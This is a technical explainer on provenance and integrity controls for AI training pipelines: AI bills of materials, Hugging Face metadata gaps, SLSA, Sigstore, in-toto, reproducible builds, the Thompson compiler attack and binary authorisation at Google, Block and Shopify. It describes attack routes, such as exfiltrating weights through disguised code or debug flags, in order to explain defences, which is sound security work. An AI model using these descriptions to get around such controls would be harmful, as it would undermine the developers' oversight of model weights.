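A developer can keep its internal records in any format, but when models and data pass between organisations, both sides benefit from a shared one. The two main shared formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as formats for bills of materials for ordinary software and now have AI extensions.

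CycloneDX came from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7, which covers machine-learning models as well as software and hardware. In an example from the CycloneDX documentation, the entry for a speech model lists its ancestors and links to a separate entry for its training data, so an engineer could follow the links much as in the trace above. The format also has fields for ethical risks and fairness assessments. But it stores hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) as optional name-value pairs, which a tool that reads only the core fields will miss.

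SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added AI and Dataset profiles in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group considered 103 possible fields and kept 20 for models and 18 for datasets. Only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields are compulsory. The group preferred fields that real projects could probably fill in, and deferred more ambitious ones. The fields cover a model's origin, architecture, training and known limitations, and a dataset's sources, collection and preparation. The AI profile also requires a statement of each model's licence, which fits SPDX's common use in checking licences.

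The Build profile may be the most useful part of SPDX for tracing a training run, though its designers intended it for software builds. It can record a digest of the configuration, the parameters, the start and end times, and the machine's environment settings.

Both formats describe what something contains and where it came from. They don't provide a live record of every copy, its current readers and its deletion date, so a developer has to track those elsewhere. They also link a model to a dataset, but the trace above depended on knowing the step at which the run opened one file. Some projects add their own fields. For example, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX for secure research environments with a field for the conditions of access to the training data.

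A bill of materials can also follow every rule of its format and be false or nearly empty.

### What public repositories leave out

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, shows how much people record when they don't have to. Uploaders can name a parent model, training datasets and a licence. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that the parent field is optional and that nobody verifies it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) collects the labels of all the site's public models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examines language models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) generates bills of materials for models with more than 100 downloads.

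| Survey | Models | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues | 1,922,385 | Data from August 2025 | 29.6% name a parent; 7.1% name training datasets |
| Ajibode and colleagues | 317,133 | Published June 2026 | Over half of licence fields are empty, as are over half of the fields for how the model was adapted |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 | Published July 2026 | 39.35% name datasets; 73.14% give a licence; 0.22% have a meaningful description |

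The last survey may have found a higher share of models naming their datasets largely because it focused on models that people use. Some blanks are also correct, because a model trained from scratch has no parent. The software that Erfan and colleagues used found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 models, probably because of its own limitations.

Entries can be wrong as well as missing. Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 different dataset names among models with at least one "like" and their ancestors, but could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset on the site. They also checked 4,077 models with permissive licence labels; 95.8 per cent lacked the licence's text, which leaves later users unsure of their rights.

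A rollback needs the model's immediate parent, so naming only the original base model isn't enough. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 models and found that about 60 per cent had no description or an uninformative one. From a manual check of 500, it estimated that fewer than half of the remaining descriptions named the actual parent.

Mistakes also occur in carefully documented projects. Pythia is a family of research models whose developers published the order in which each model saw its training data. One of the models is labelled as trained on a deduplicated version of the data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) found no significant match between the model and that version, but a very strong match with the original data (p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰), so the label is probably wrong. An engineer who relied on the label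 while tracing a poisoned document could wrongly rule out that model.

Researchers can recover some missing links. Ajibode and colleagues predicted blank labels from configuration files and the site's tags, which raised the number of chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. These predictions are too uncertain to justify declaring a model safe. Bin Adil and Aamir compare the models' weights instead. In a test with 15 models and eight possible parents, their tool identified the correct parent for all 13 models that had one and made no false matches. The test was small, and the method cannot detect when a model was trained only on another model's answers, so it would miss small-1.

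### How much of this applies to a closed laboratory

The percentages don't transfer to AI laboratories. Both hobbyists and companies upload to Hugging Face, and they can leave most fields blank. A laboratory has the original logs and can refuse to run a job with an incomplete record. Erfan and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to private or company registries. A frontier developer's records of its own training runs are probably much better than the public average, but outsiders can't check this.

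Some of the causes also apply in laboratories. A researcher hurrying to finish an experiment has little reason to fill in an optional field. Laboratories also use public models and datasets, so they inherit the gaps in those records. Hong and colleagues, citing Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4, report that the company inadvertently trained an early version of the model on hallucinated text from Claude 3, and that the new model repeated the errors. One case can't show how common this is, but it suggests that even a well-funded laboratory can lose track of where its data came from.

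### Keeping the records current

Inventories become outdated easily. A researcher copies a checkpoint to another cluster for a quick test and forgets to update the inventory. After a few months, the inventory lists files that no longer exist and omits others that do. During an incident, that can be worse than having no inventory, because the team may wrongly conclude from it that a model is unaffected.

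It is best to have software write the records instead of relying on people. When a job starts, the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, already has the code commit, the container image and the account that launched the job. The data loader can log the digest of each file it opens, and the storage system handles every write and deletion. Together, these systems could fill in most of the record for base-60k. The developer can also make records compulsory by having the storage system reject checkpoints from unregistered jobs.

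Existing tools do part of this. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) generates SPDX bills of materials from MLflow, a widely used tool for logging machine-learning experiments. It combines fixed rules with language models, so an engineer using its output in an incident would want to know which entries came from a language model rather than a log. *AIBoMGen*, whose platform writes its record during training, argues that most mainstream training platforms are designed more for ease of use and flexibility than for auditability. If so, many developers would have to add such records themselves.

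Automatic records have gaps too. If a program reads a checkpoint into memory and sends it elsewhere, the storage system logs the read but not the copy. An attacker who controls the scheduler can write false entries. People still have to decide who owns a file and how sensitive it is, although good defaults help. For instance, a new checkpoint could keep its parent's sensitivity level until the owner changes it.

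Developers therefore also need to check their storage against the inventory regularly, to find unrecorded files and missing ones. Matching digests will not identify a quantised copy of a model, but comparing weights might. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of the open model Mistral-7B with the original, the similarity score was 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Neither method would identify a copy that a thief had encrypted.

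## How code integrity is verified, from source to binary

The inventory record for base-60k lists a code commit, `c4d8f1…`, and the container image that ran it, `e05b77…`. These digests identify the source and the image, but they don't show that the image was built from that source. An engineer could have built the image from an altered copy on a laptop, or an intruder on the build machine could have added a library that copies the weights. Software engineers use a chain of checks to connect a running program to code that people have read, from when someone writes a change to when someone else uses the result.

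### Signed commits and a second reader

Git, the most widely used version-control system, identifies each commit by a digest that covers the files, the author's name, the date and the identifiers of the commits just before it. Anyone who alters an old commit changes its identifier and those of all the commits that follow, and colleagues with earlier copies can see the mismatch. But the author's name is ordinary text, and anyone who can add commits can type in a colleague's. A signed commit ties the change to the author's key. An author who means harm can still sign a malicious change, and someone who steals the author's laptop may be able to as well.

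A second reader gives some protection against both. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification that includes key ideas from Google's internal controls, has rules for such reviews in its *Source* requirements. At the strictest level, two trusted people, one of whom can be the author, must agree to every change to a protected branch. They have to approve the final version, because otherwise an author could get harmless code approved and add a line just before merging it. Approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, so code that passed review for an experiment needs a new review before it enters the main training code.

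SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. So if an AI agent submits a change under its own account, two people have to review it, unless the organisation exempts the agent as a "trusted robot". SLSA allows such exemptions for tools like Dependabot, which updates packages automatically, provided that no single person can influence the robot's code or identity. That condition suits a simple tool better than an AI agent, whose behaviour also depends on the text it reads.

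Two-party review is controversial among SLSA's contributors, who left it out for a time because they couldn't agree (SLSA, 2025). Many open-source projects have only one active maintainer, which probably explains some of the resistance. It also means that the code a company imports rarely gets as much scrutiny as the code it writes itself. Google says it often lacks the same review controls for every change outside developers make to the open-source code it uses.

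### A build that the author cannot alter

Machines run a binary built from the source code that reviewers read. Anyone who controls the build machine can therefore add code that no reviewer saw, as intruders did at the software company SolarWinds. An engineer's laptop is also a poor place to build, because the engineer can change anything on it.

SLSA describes a build platform as a control plane and a temporary build environment. The control plane takes the request, fetches the source and starts the environment, where the project's own build steps run. These steps can be any code. Once they finish, the control plane writes the provenance. At SLSA's highest build level, the platform must keep the build steps away from the key that signs this record. It must also stop builds from influencing one another. For instance, if two builds shared a cache of compiled files, a malicious build could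 put a doctored library there for the other to use.

In SLSA's format, the provenance statement for the training image might contain the following, with invented values:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | `train-image`, digest `e05b77…` | Ties the statement to one artifact |
| Predicate type | SLSA provenance, version 1 | Identifies the format of the remaining fields |
| Build type | Container build | Defines what the parameters mean |
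| External parameters | Repository `research/train`, branch `main` | Records what the requester chose |
| Internal parameters | Machine size and other platform settings | Helps engineers debug the build |
| Resolved dependencies | Commit `c4d8f1…`, base image `77d0a2…`, package digests | Lists the exact inputs |
| Builder | The company's build service | Identifies the platform that the verifier has to trust |
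| Metadata | Build number, start and finish times | Leads an investigator to the right logs |
| By-products | Digest of the build log | Covers files other than the image itself |

Under SLSA, build platforms need to list dependencies only on a best-effort basis, so the list may omit a package that the build steps downloaded. An engineer still needs a bill of materials for a full list of components.

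Even accurate provenance can mislead. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes a problem with version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python package. Its attestation listed the commit that triggered the release process, but that process then added a commit that updated the version number. A rebuilding tool that relied on the attestation fetched the earlier commit and produced version 1.5.1. The tool's developers have since fixed this. An engineer investigating a tampered release could make the same mistake and inspect the wrong code.

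### What the user of an artifact has to check

The team that runs the training cluster now has an image and a signed statement about it. Its software should:

1. recompute the image's digest and compare it with the subject;
2. check the statement's signature against the build platform's public key;
3. compare the builder, build type and external parameters with values that the team chose in advance.

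Verification software needs to check both the signature and the repository that the build came from. Suppose an attacker copies the repository, adds a backdoor and has the same build platform build the copy. The platform works as intended and signs an accurate statement. Only the repository name would reveal the attack, and the software can detect it only if someone has configured it with the expected repository.

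People who install a web browser won't verify its code themselves, so the producer can do it for them before release. *The Chromium Chronicle #23* (Mukherjee, 2021) describes how Google does this for Chrome. The build system signs a manifest of the sources, build parameters and output digests. Google's signing system signs the browser only after a policy service has checked the manifest. Users who check the release signature benefit from these earlier checks but have to trust Google that they happened. Binary authorisation relies on a similar check.

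### Short-lived keys and a public log

In conventional signing, the developer has to guard a private key for years and may never find out that someone has copied it.

Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to keep such a key. It relies on OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets one online service confirm a user's identity to another. To sign the training image, a build job would go through these steps:

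1. It creates a new pair of keys.
2. It obtains a token from a login provider, such as GitHub, that identifies the job and its repository.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate linking that key to that identity. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.
4. It signs the image's digest, records the signature and certificate in a public log, and deletes the private key.

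The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone uses the image. The signature remains valid because a trusted timestamp shows that the image was signed within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. The verifier also checks that the certificate belongs to the expected identity, since anyone with an account can get a certificate in their own name.

An attacker now gains little by stealing old keys and has to take over the account or the build job instead. The developer has to trust the login provider and Sigstore, because either could help someone impersonate the build job.

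The public log helps to detect such impersonation. Suppose someone takes over the build job and signs a malicious image. The signature is valid, but verifiers also require proof that it is in the log, so the attacker has to record it there. A program that watches the log for entries under the developer's identity then finds one that matches no planned release. Without the log, the developer might learn of the signature only if a victim sent back a copy of the image.

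The log is append-only. Its operator regularly publishes a digest of all entries to date, so anyone who kept an earlier digest can detect a deleted or altered entry. The operator could still show different people different versions of the log, and they can detect this only by comparing what they received. The log doesn't prevent the first use of a bad image, and it is of little use to a developer that doesn't monitor it.

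A closed laboratory might not want to publish the names and timing of its internal builds. It can run its own copy of the service, but then only insiders can watch the log. If the laboratory is worried about its own administrators, it needs to store copies of the log's digests somewhere they can't reach.

### Checking every step with in-toto

A provenance statement covers one build, while in-toto, an open framework, can cover the whole sequence of steps. The project's owner writes and signs a "layout", which lists the required steps, who may carry out each one, and how files should pass between them. For the training image, the layout might require a test service to test the code and the build platform to build it. Whoever carries out a step signs a record containing the digests of the step's input and output files.

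The verifier then checks that every step has a record with a permitted signature and that the files match from one step to the next. If someone skips the tests, that step will have no valid record. If someone changes the code after the tests, the build platform's digest won't match the test service's. In-toto can't detect a test service that signs its record without running the tests, and anyone who steals the owner's key can write a new layout with fewer steps.

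SLSA defines what its statements must contain to reach a particular level and recommends in-toto's format for them. Many projects use only in-toto's format, so an in-toto statement on a package doesn't mean that anyone has written or checked a layout.

### SLSA's tracks and levels

SLSA's current version, 1.2, has a track for builds and another for source code. Level 0 means no guarantees.

| Level | What it requires | What it rules out |
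|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | Provenance, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the official repository |
| Build 2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | Builds that can't affect each other or reach the signing key | Tampering during the build by an insider, a stolen account or another user of the platform |
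| Source 1 | Version control | Confusion over which version of the code someone means |
| Source 2 | A permanent history, with a record of who changed what | Rewriting the history unnoticed |
| Source 3 | Continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules on protected branches | Skipping a required test or other control |
| Source 4 | Agreement by two trusted people | A malicious change by one person alone |

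SLSA's tracks are independent. A program could reach Build 3 with Source 1, meaning that a well-protected platform would have built code that only its author had read. A program's level also doesn't depend on the levels of the packages it uses, because otherwise no program could reach a level until all its suppliers had. For a training stack with thousands of packages, a high level for the finished image therefore reveals little about most of the code inside it.

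According to SLSA, defeating Build 3 takes an exploit "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries". This claim does not cover the strongest attackers in RAND's scheme. SLSA may add a stricter level, Build 4, but has not yet defined it. Ideas for it include fixing every input in advance and making builds reproducible.

### Rebuilding as a test of the build machine

All the build levels rely on the build platform's own record of the build. An attacker who controls the whole platform can add a backdoor to the image and sign a record that omits it. If the build is reproducible, rebuilding the image on a different machine with the same tools can expose the tampering. If the two images' digests differ, at least one of the machines needs investigating.

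Most ordinary builds fail this test for harmless reasons. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) lists timestamps and build folder names as the common ones. A program that stores its build time will have a different digest after each build. Developers can remove most of these differences, for example by using the date of the last commit instead of the current time. This matters for security because an attacker's change is much easier to miss among hundreds of harmless ones.

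The machines also need to be independent. SLSA warns that if every rebuilder runs the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can compromise all of them. A company with secret code must therefore either show the code to outsiders or pay for several separate build systems of its own. SLSA considers the second option "likely prohibitively expensive". A frontier developer could reduce the cost by rebuilding only the few programs that can read the weights.

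### The compromised compiler

Two independent machines can still agree on a bad result if they use the same compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in the lecture he gave on receiving the Turing Award, which appeared in print in 1984. His attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
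2. The attacker adds another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting compiler and restores the original, clean source.

The source code of both the compiler and the login program is now clean. But the installed compiler still adds the secret password to every login program it compiles, and when someone uses it to compile a new version of itself, the new version contains both changes. A reviewer could read every line of source code and find nothing. On a training cluster, the target might be the program that loads the weights.

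David A. Wheeler's answer, published in 2005 and extended in his 2009 doctoral thesis, is called diverse double-compiling. It uses another compiler that the attacker is unlikely to have tampered with. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code s, and the other compiler T. In the simplest case, A is the result of compiling s with A itself. The test is then:

- stage 1 = s compiled with T
- stage 2 = s compiled with stage 1
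- stage 2 should be identical to A, bit for bit

Stage 1 will not be identical to A, because T and A turn the same source into different machine code. But if T compiles s faithfully, stage 1 behaves as s describes. If A has not been tampered with, it also behaves as s describes, so the two should give the same output for the same input. Compiling s with A produces A, so stage 2, the result of compiling s with stage 1, must then be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes, stage 2 will lack them and the files will differ.

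The test works only if compiling is reproducible. T can be a poor compiler, and can even contain backdoors, as long as nothing in it would affect this test. It can also be slow, since the tester uses it only once. Wheeler demonstrated the method on the small compiler tcc in 2005, and his thesis added the much larger GCC and a Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor. A match shows that A corresponds to its source, but people still have to review that source.

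Wheeler's test also requires the compiler's source code. Parts of the NVIDIA software that compiles programs into GPU code are closed-source, so a developer that buys NVIDIA's chips can't run the test on those parts and has to rely on NVIDIA's own controls.

### Approved code can still be malicious

Each of these checks stops a particular attack and misses others:

| Check | Attack it stops | Attack it misses |
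|---|---|---|
| Signed commit | Adding code under a colleague's name | Using the author's stolen key |
| Review by a second person | A backdoor that one engineer adds alone | Collusion, or a backdoor that the reviewer overlooks |
| Isolated build | Altering the output from a laptop or another build | Taking over the build platform |
| Provenance check | Substituting an image from an altered repository | Malicious code in the expected repository |
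| Signature | Changing the artifact after signing | Tampering before signing, or theft of the key |
| Transparency log | Secretly signing as the developer, though only after the fact | A false entry that nobody looks for |
| In-toto layout | Skipping a step, or changing files between steps | Dishonest work by a permitted party |
| Independent rebuild | Adding code on one build machine | Malicious source, or a bad tool that both builds use |
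| Diverse double-compiling | Hidden code in a compiler's binary | A backdoor in the compiler's source |

Build checks can't detect malicious code that was approved in review. Suppose an engineer adds a few lines to the training code that send parts of the weights to an outside server, disguised as error reporting, and a colleague approves them. The build platform builds exactly what the repository contains, so the provenance is accurate, the signature is valid, and an independent rebuild produces the same digest. The backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils came from one of the project's trusted maintainers. SLSA explicitly excludes from its scope code quality and producers who intentionally make malicious software.

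An attacker can also misuse the release process. Dietrich and White describe how someone hijacked the automated workflow of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package, and used it to publish versions that mined cryptocurrency. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that the project's attestations helped responders audit the malicious activity during and after the attack.

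### How many packages rebuild identically

Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, has some of the best results. On 9 May 2026, Levsen reported that in forky, the version in development, 97.2 per cent of packages for the processors in most PCs and servers rebuilt identically, as did 98.3 per cent of packages that work on any processor. For trixie, the current stable release, the figures were 95.6 and 91.7 per cent. These rebuilds recreate the conditions of Debian's original build as closely as possible, so they test Debian's build machines.

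The Reproducible Builds project also runs a test that varies build conditions to find packages whose output changes as a result. In Debian forky, 95.4 per cent of packages passed.

In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the team would block new packages that aren't reproducible, meaning they don't rebuild identically, and existing packages that stop being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for an exception if they explain why they can't fix the problem (Debian, 2026). Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

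Most machine-learning code comes through the Python Package Index (PyPI), where the results are much worse. Dietrich and White tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular packages with the tools Macaron and OSS Rebuild.

| | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that the tool could rebuild | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Rebuilds identical to the published file | 1,092 (15.4%) | 1,131 (19.1%) |

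Each tool therefore reproduced only about a tenth of the releases it tried. Most of the differences came from metadata, such as a line with the packaging tool's version, so the low rate is poor evidence of tampering. Every package also contains a list of its files' digests, so a harmless difference in one file causes another in the list. Dietrich and White then used software that ignores such differences to compare the packages. Among rebuilds from matching source code, 60.2 per cent of Macaron's and 78.9 per cent of OSS Rebuild's counted as equivalent to the published versions. A looser comparison can also make tampering easier to hide, so Dietrich and White had to prevent forgery of the fields that the software uses to decide whether two files match.

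Debian has an advantage because it builds packages on its own machines and records the conditions of each build. PyPI accepts files that developers have built elsewhere, and rebuilders often have to guess how those files were built. Macaron's most common problem was failing to find the source repository or commit. The study also left out packages with compiled components, which neither tool builds, so it excluded PyTorch and many of the other packages that do the heavy computation in training.

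Builds also become harder to reproduce over time. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had reproduced. Of these, 83 per cent still built, and 94 per cent of those were identical to the originals (Reproducible Builds, 2026). Missing dependencies caused about three-quarters of the failures. A developer that wants to recheck a training image years later should therefore keep its own copies of everything used to build it.

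### How many packages have attestations

PyPI introduced attestations in November 2024 and counted more than 20,000 at launch (PyPI, 2024). They replace PGP signatures, which PyPI had already disabled, as Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains. The attestations include the source repository, commit and build workflow, and use Sigstore's short-lived certificates.

To use attestations, a project first has to set up "trusted publishing", in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named build workflow instead of from anyone with the project's password or token. PyPI (2025) reported at the end of 2025 that more than 50,000 projects did this and accounted for more than 20 per cent of the year's uploads. The share of uploads with attestations can't be higher than the share made through trusted publishing, but it may not be much lower, because Sigstore says that projects using the standard GitHub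 workflow produce attestations by default.

Other registries have followed. EuroPython's *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026) lists npm, the main JavaScript registry, and the registries for Rust and Ruby.

An attestation protects users only if their software checks for it. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* discusses a case in which attackers uploaded malicious releases of a project directly to PyPI. If the project had used attestations, users with a lock file, which records the exact packages to install, could have noticed that the new releases lacked them. This works only for projects that normally publish attestations. According to the 2025 figures, most PyPI uploads have none, so a developer can't simply reject every package without one.

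## Binary authorisation in operation

Binary authorisation automatically checks a program's origin and approvals whenever someone tries to run it on a company's servers, and blocks any program that doesn't meet the company's policy. The best-documented example is Google's Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg assigns Google's programs to machines and runs services such as Search, Maps and YouTube. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, report that Google launches more than 4 billion containers a week, far too many for people to approve one by one.

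### Four steps before a job starts

By default, code at Google goes through four steps on its way to running:

1. An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer reviews it. The owners of the affected system have to approve it.
2. The central build system builds the code and signs a record of its provenance.
3. The system packs the resulting program into a container image. Someone then submits a job to Borg, with a configuration that names the image and sets its command-line flags, the options a program receives when it starts.
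4. Borg runs the job under a service identity, which is like a user account that belongs to a service instead of a person.

Only the staff responsible for a service can start or change jobs under its identity. When a job starts, Borg gives it a certificate. The job presents this certificate to other services, such as databases, which use it to decide what the job may read.

BAB checks a job just before Borg issues the certificate. Borg's central controller queries BAB to find out whether the job meets the policy for the identity it would use. If the job fails the check, Borg doesn't start it, even if the person who submitted it is authorised to run jobs for that service.

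Each service's owners write its policy, and changing the policy requires a code review. There are three default rules:

- The code must be auditable. Provenance has to link the image to human-readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code must be submitted. It has to come from a specified place in Google's repository, which generally means that someone has reviewed it.
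- The configuration must be submitted. Flags and other settings go through the same review as code.

### Trusting code instead of people

Google (2019) describes BAB as a move from "job identity" to "code identity". With job identity, a company that trusts a service also has to trust everyone who can start jobs for it. For example, twelve engineers might be able to run a service called `answer`, which loads a model's weights and answers users' questions. Any of them, or a thief with one of their passwords, could start a job under `answer`'s identity that copies the weights to another server. The storage system would accept the identity and release the weights. With code identity, the storage system still accepts `answer`'s identity, but only code that meets `answer`'s policy can use it.

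The thief could instead run the program under an identity for test jobs, which often has a looser policy. The program would start, but the test identity has no permission to read the weights. The company therefore only has to keep unapproved programs away from the identities that give access to something valuable. It could hardly prevent every such program from running, because engineers try out new code all day.

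This protection fails if there is another way to reach the data. If engineers can read the weights from their own accounts, a thief can bypass Borg. Sharing one identity among many programs also weakens the protection, because the policy has to admit all of them and a flaw in any one could expose the weights.

The binary authorisation check also catches honest mistakes. *Deploying Code*, a book chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and other Google engineers, gives the example of an engineer who accidentally builds a program from code that includes unreviewed changes. The engineer is authorised to deploy the service, so a check of the engineer's permissions would allow the deployment.

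### One policy, three requests

Imagine that the policy for `answer` consists of Google's three default rules and names `serving/answer` as the approved source. Three requests to start a job arrive:

| | Request A | Request B | Request C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Built by the central build system from reviewed code | Built on an engineer's laptop from the same code | Same image as request A |
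| Flags | As in the reviewed configuration | As in the reviewed configuration | One extra flag, `--debug-dump=/shared`, added by hand |
| Is the code auditable? | Yes | No, because it has no signed provenance | Yes |
| Is the code submitted? | Yes | Unknown, without provenance | Yes |
| Is the configuration submitted? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Job starts and gets its certificate | Refused | Refused |

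Request B fails the rule on auditable code. The engineer may be honest, and the program may behave exactly like the one in request A, but BAB cannot distinguish it from a program with a backdoor. The engineer can fix this by building the program with the central build system. If the engineer used that system to build unreviewed code, the provenance would be valid, but the rule on submitted code would block the job.

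Request C fails only the rule on configuration. Its image is approved, but the extra flag turns on a debugging feature that writes the contents of memory, including the weights, to a shared folder. Spradlin and colleagues observe that engineers who know not to build a production program from locally modified code may still change its configuration without hesitation. To run this job, the engineer would have to add the flag to the configuration file and have a colleague approve the change.

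A year-old version of `answer` with a serious security hole would pass all three default rules, because a colleague reviewed it at the time. Spradlin and colleagues suggest further rules for such cases, for instance requiring a recent build or a recent scan that found no known vulnerabilities.

### Speed, error messages and later checks

Every job has to wait for the check, so Google aimed to complete it within 100 milliseconds. Spradlin and colleagues describe an early design that missed this target by several orders of magnitude. The system used each file's digest to look up its provenance in a database. But identical files have identical digests, and many different builds produce an empty file, so the digest of the empty file had millions of records. The system had to search them for one that met the policy. If it found none, the engineer saw only a message like "None of these 497,129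 records met the policy."

Spradlin and colleagues now recommend sending the provenance along with the artifact instead of looking it up. They also replaced their flexible policy language with a very limited one, because the flexible one made it impossible to give engineers useful error messages. Useful error messages also help security, since staff who can't work out why a job failed will be more tempted to ask for an exception.

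Google also checks running jobs against their policies at least once a day. This finds jobs that started before a policy became stricter, or that someone deployed with the emergency override. BAB notifies the service's owners, who have to deal with the job themselves, so a job that breaks the policy could run for a day or more before anyone acts. The check covers only what someone deployed, so it wouldn't reveal an attacker who exploited a bug to break into an approved job after it started.

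### Versions for Kubernetes

Many other companies run their containers on Kubernetes, an open-source system similar to Borg. By default, Kubernetes runs any image it can fetch. Companies can add an admission controller, a program that approves or refuses each request before Kubernetes acts on it. An attacker could bypass the controller by sending a job directly to a worker machine, so Spradlin and colleagues advise configuring workers to accept jobs only from the cluster's control plane.

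Block's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* explains how the financial technology company added signature checks to its existing admission controller. The controller needs to check only Pods, the groups of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts, because all other requests for containers end up creating Pods. For each image, the controller finds the rule for the image's source and verifies the signature against the key named in that rule. It can also check signed details such as the code repository, branch and build system. Block has several build systems with different keys, and an image fails the check if the wrong build system for its registry signed it.

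Block's controller has ten seconds to verify all the images in a request, and each verification needs calls to Amazon's image registry and key service. A single update can start many Pods within seconds, so the controller caches each result for an hour under the image's reference. If the reference is a tag such as `latest`, the tag can move to a different image during that hour, and the cached approval might then admit an unverified image. A reference that includes a digest, as in Block's own example, always points to the same image.

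If the controller doesn't answer in time, Kubernetes normally refuses the request. But in the parts of the cluster reserved for system components, requests go through when the controller fails ("failing open"), probably because a cluster that couldn't start its own components would have trouble recovering from a fault. Block has an alert for when the controller fails open.

Shopify, an e-commerce company, uses the version of binary authorisation that Google sells to its cloud customers. Google initially provided the software that checks signatures but not a service to create them, so Shopify wrote its own signing service, called Voucher. Every build pipeline sends Voucher the location of each new image. Voucher can check whether the image came from one of Shopify's repositories, whether several people approved the change, and how many known vulnerabilities it contains. Each check has its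 own signing key. Each cluster has a list of the signatures it requires, so a cluster that handles regulated data can have stricter rules than one for experiments.

| | Google | Block | Shopify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each policy covers | One service identity | Images from a particular source | One cluster |
| Who builds the software | Mostly one central system | Several systems with different keys | Build pipelines that all report to Voucher |
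| What the check examines | Provenance and configuration | Signatures and signed build details | One signature for each required check |

Google links an image to the identity of one service, but neither Block nor Shopify describes doing this. If a policy covers a whole cluster, any image approved for that cluster could pass the check under any identity in it. An attacker might find an approved image that contains general-purpose tools and run it under the `answer` identity. To prevent this, the company would need a separate control on who can use that identity.

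Checking an image's signature also doesn't cover the flags, so request C could pass. Block's admission controller separately applies security rules to each workload's settings, but Block doesn't say whether the controller checks that a colleague reviewed them. Spradlin and colleagues suggest making the deployment process accept only reviewed configuration files, which would close this gap.

Google says that adopting BAB was easier because most of its teams already used the same systems for storing, reviewing, building and deploying code. Lees and Chuvakin call it "a huge challenge" to enforce such rules on teams that use different tools, and recommend that one central team control the route to production. An AI laboratory whose research groups launch jobs in different ways would probably face the same difficulty.

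Images from outside the company lack the signatures that internal builds have. In *Deploy only what you trust*, Guo explains that customers of Google's product can instead approve such images by name or by digest. Approving by name is more convenient, but it also admits anything someone later publishes under that name.

Companies can start by only logging what the policy would have blocked. Google did this at first, according to Lees and Chuvakin, but its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually monitors only briefly before blocking.

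### Allowlisting on laptops and servers

Engineers also run programs directly on laptops and on servers outside the cluster, where neither Borg nor Kubernetes can check them. Binary allowlisting, which Anthropic says it uses, covers these machines. An agent on each machine decides whether a program may run, usually by comparing it with a list of approved programs or signers. One such agent is Santa, an open-source tool for Macs that Google used for over a decade. North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization*, part of the tool's documentation, describes several kinds of rule:

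| Rule | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | One exact file | Every update needs a new rule |
| Signing ID | Any version of one program from one developer | Includes old versions with known flaws |
| Certificate | Everything signed with one certificate | A thief with the signing key can sign anything |
| Team ID | Everything a developer signs, under any of its certificates | Includes programs that the company never considered |
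| Path | Any program in a matching location | Anyone who can write to that location can add a program |

Santa applies the most specific rule that matches. A company could therefore allow everything from one software developer but block that developer's cloud-storage app. Santa checks a program's path only if no other rule matches.

Santa blocks unknown programs in Lockdown mode but lets them run in Monitor mode, where it blocks only programs that a rule specifically forbids. If a developer says it has installed allowlisting software on all its laptops, an outsider would want to know which mode the software runs in.

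Software engineers create a new program each time they compile their code, so Lockdown mode could stop them from doing their work. An optional rule in Santa lets any program produced by an approved compiler run for six months on the machine where it was compiled. But an intruder who can use the compiler can turn malicious source code into an approved program.

Keeping the allowlist up to date also takes a lot of work. North Pole Security reports in its slides on Santa that most of Google's laptops and desktops blocked unknown programs by default, but that maintaining allowlists was "not feasible at scale". Google let its staff do much of the work through a system called Upvote. According to Google Cloud, when Santa blocks an unknown program, the user sees the results of a malware scan and can vote to allow it.

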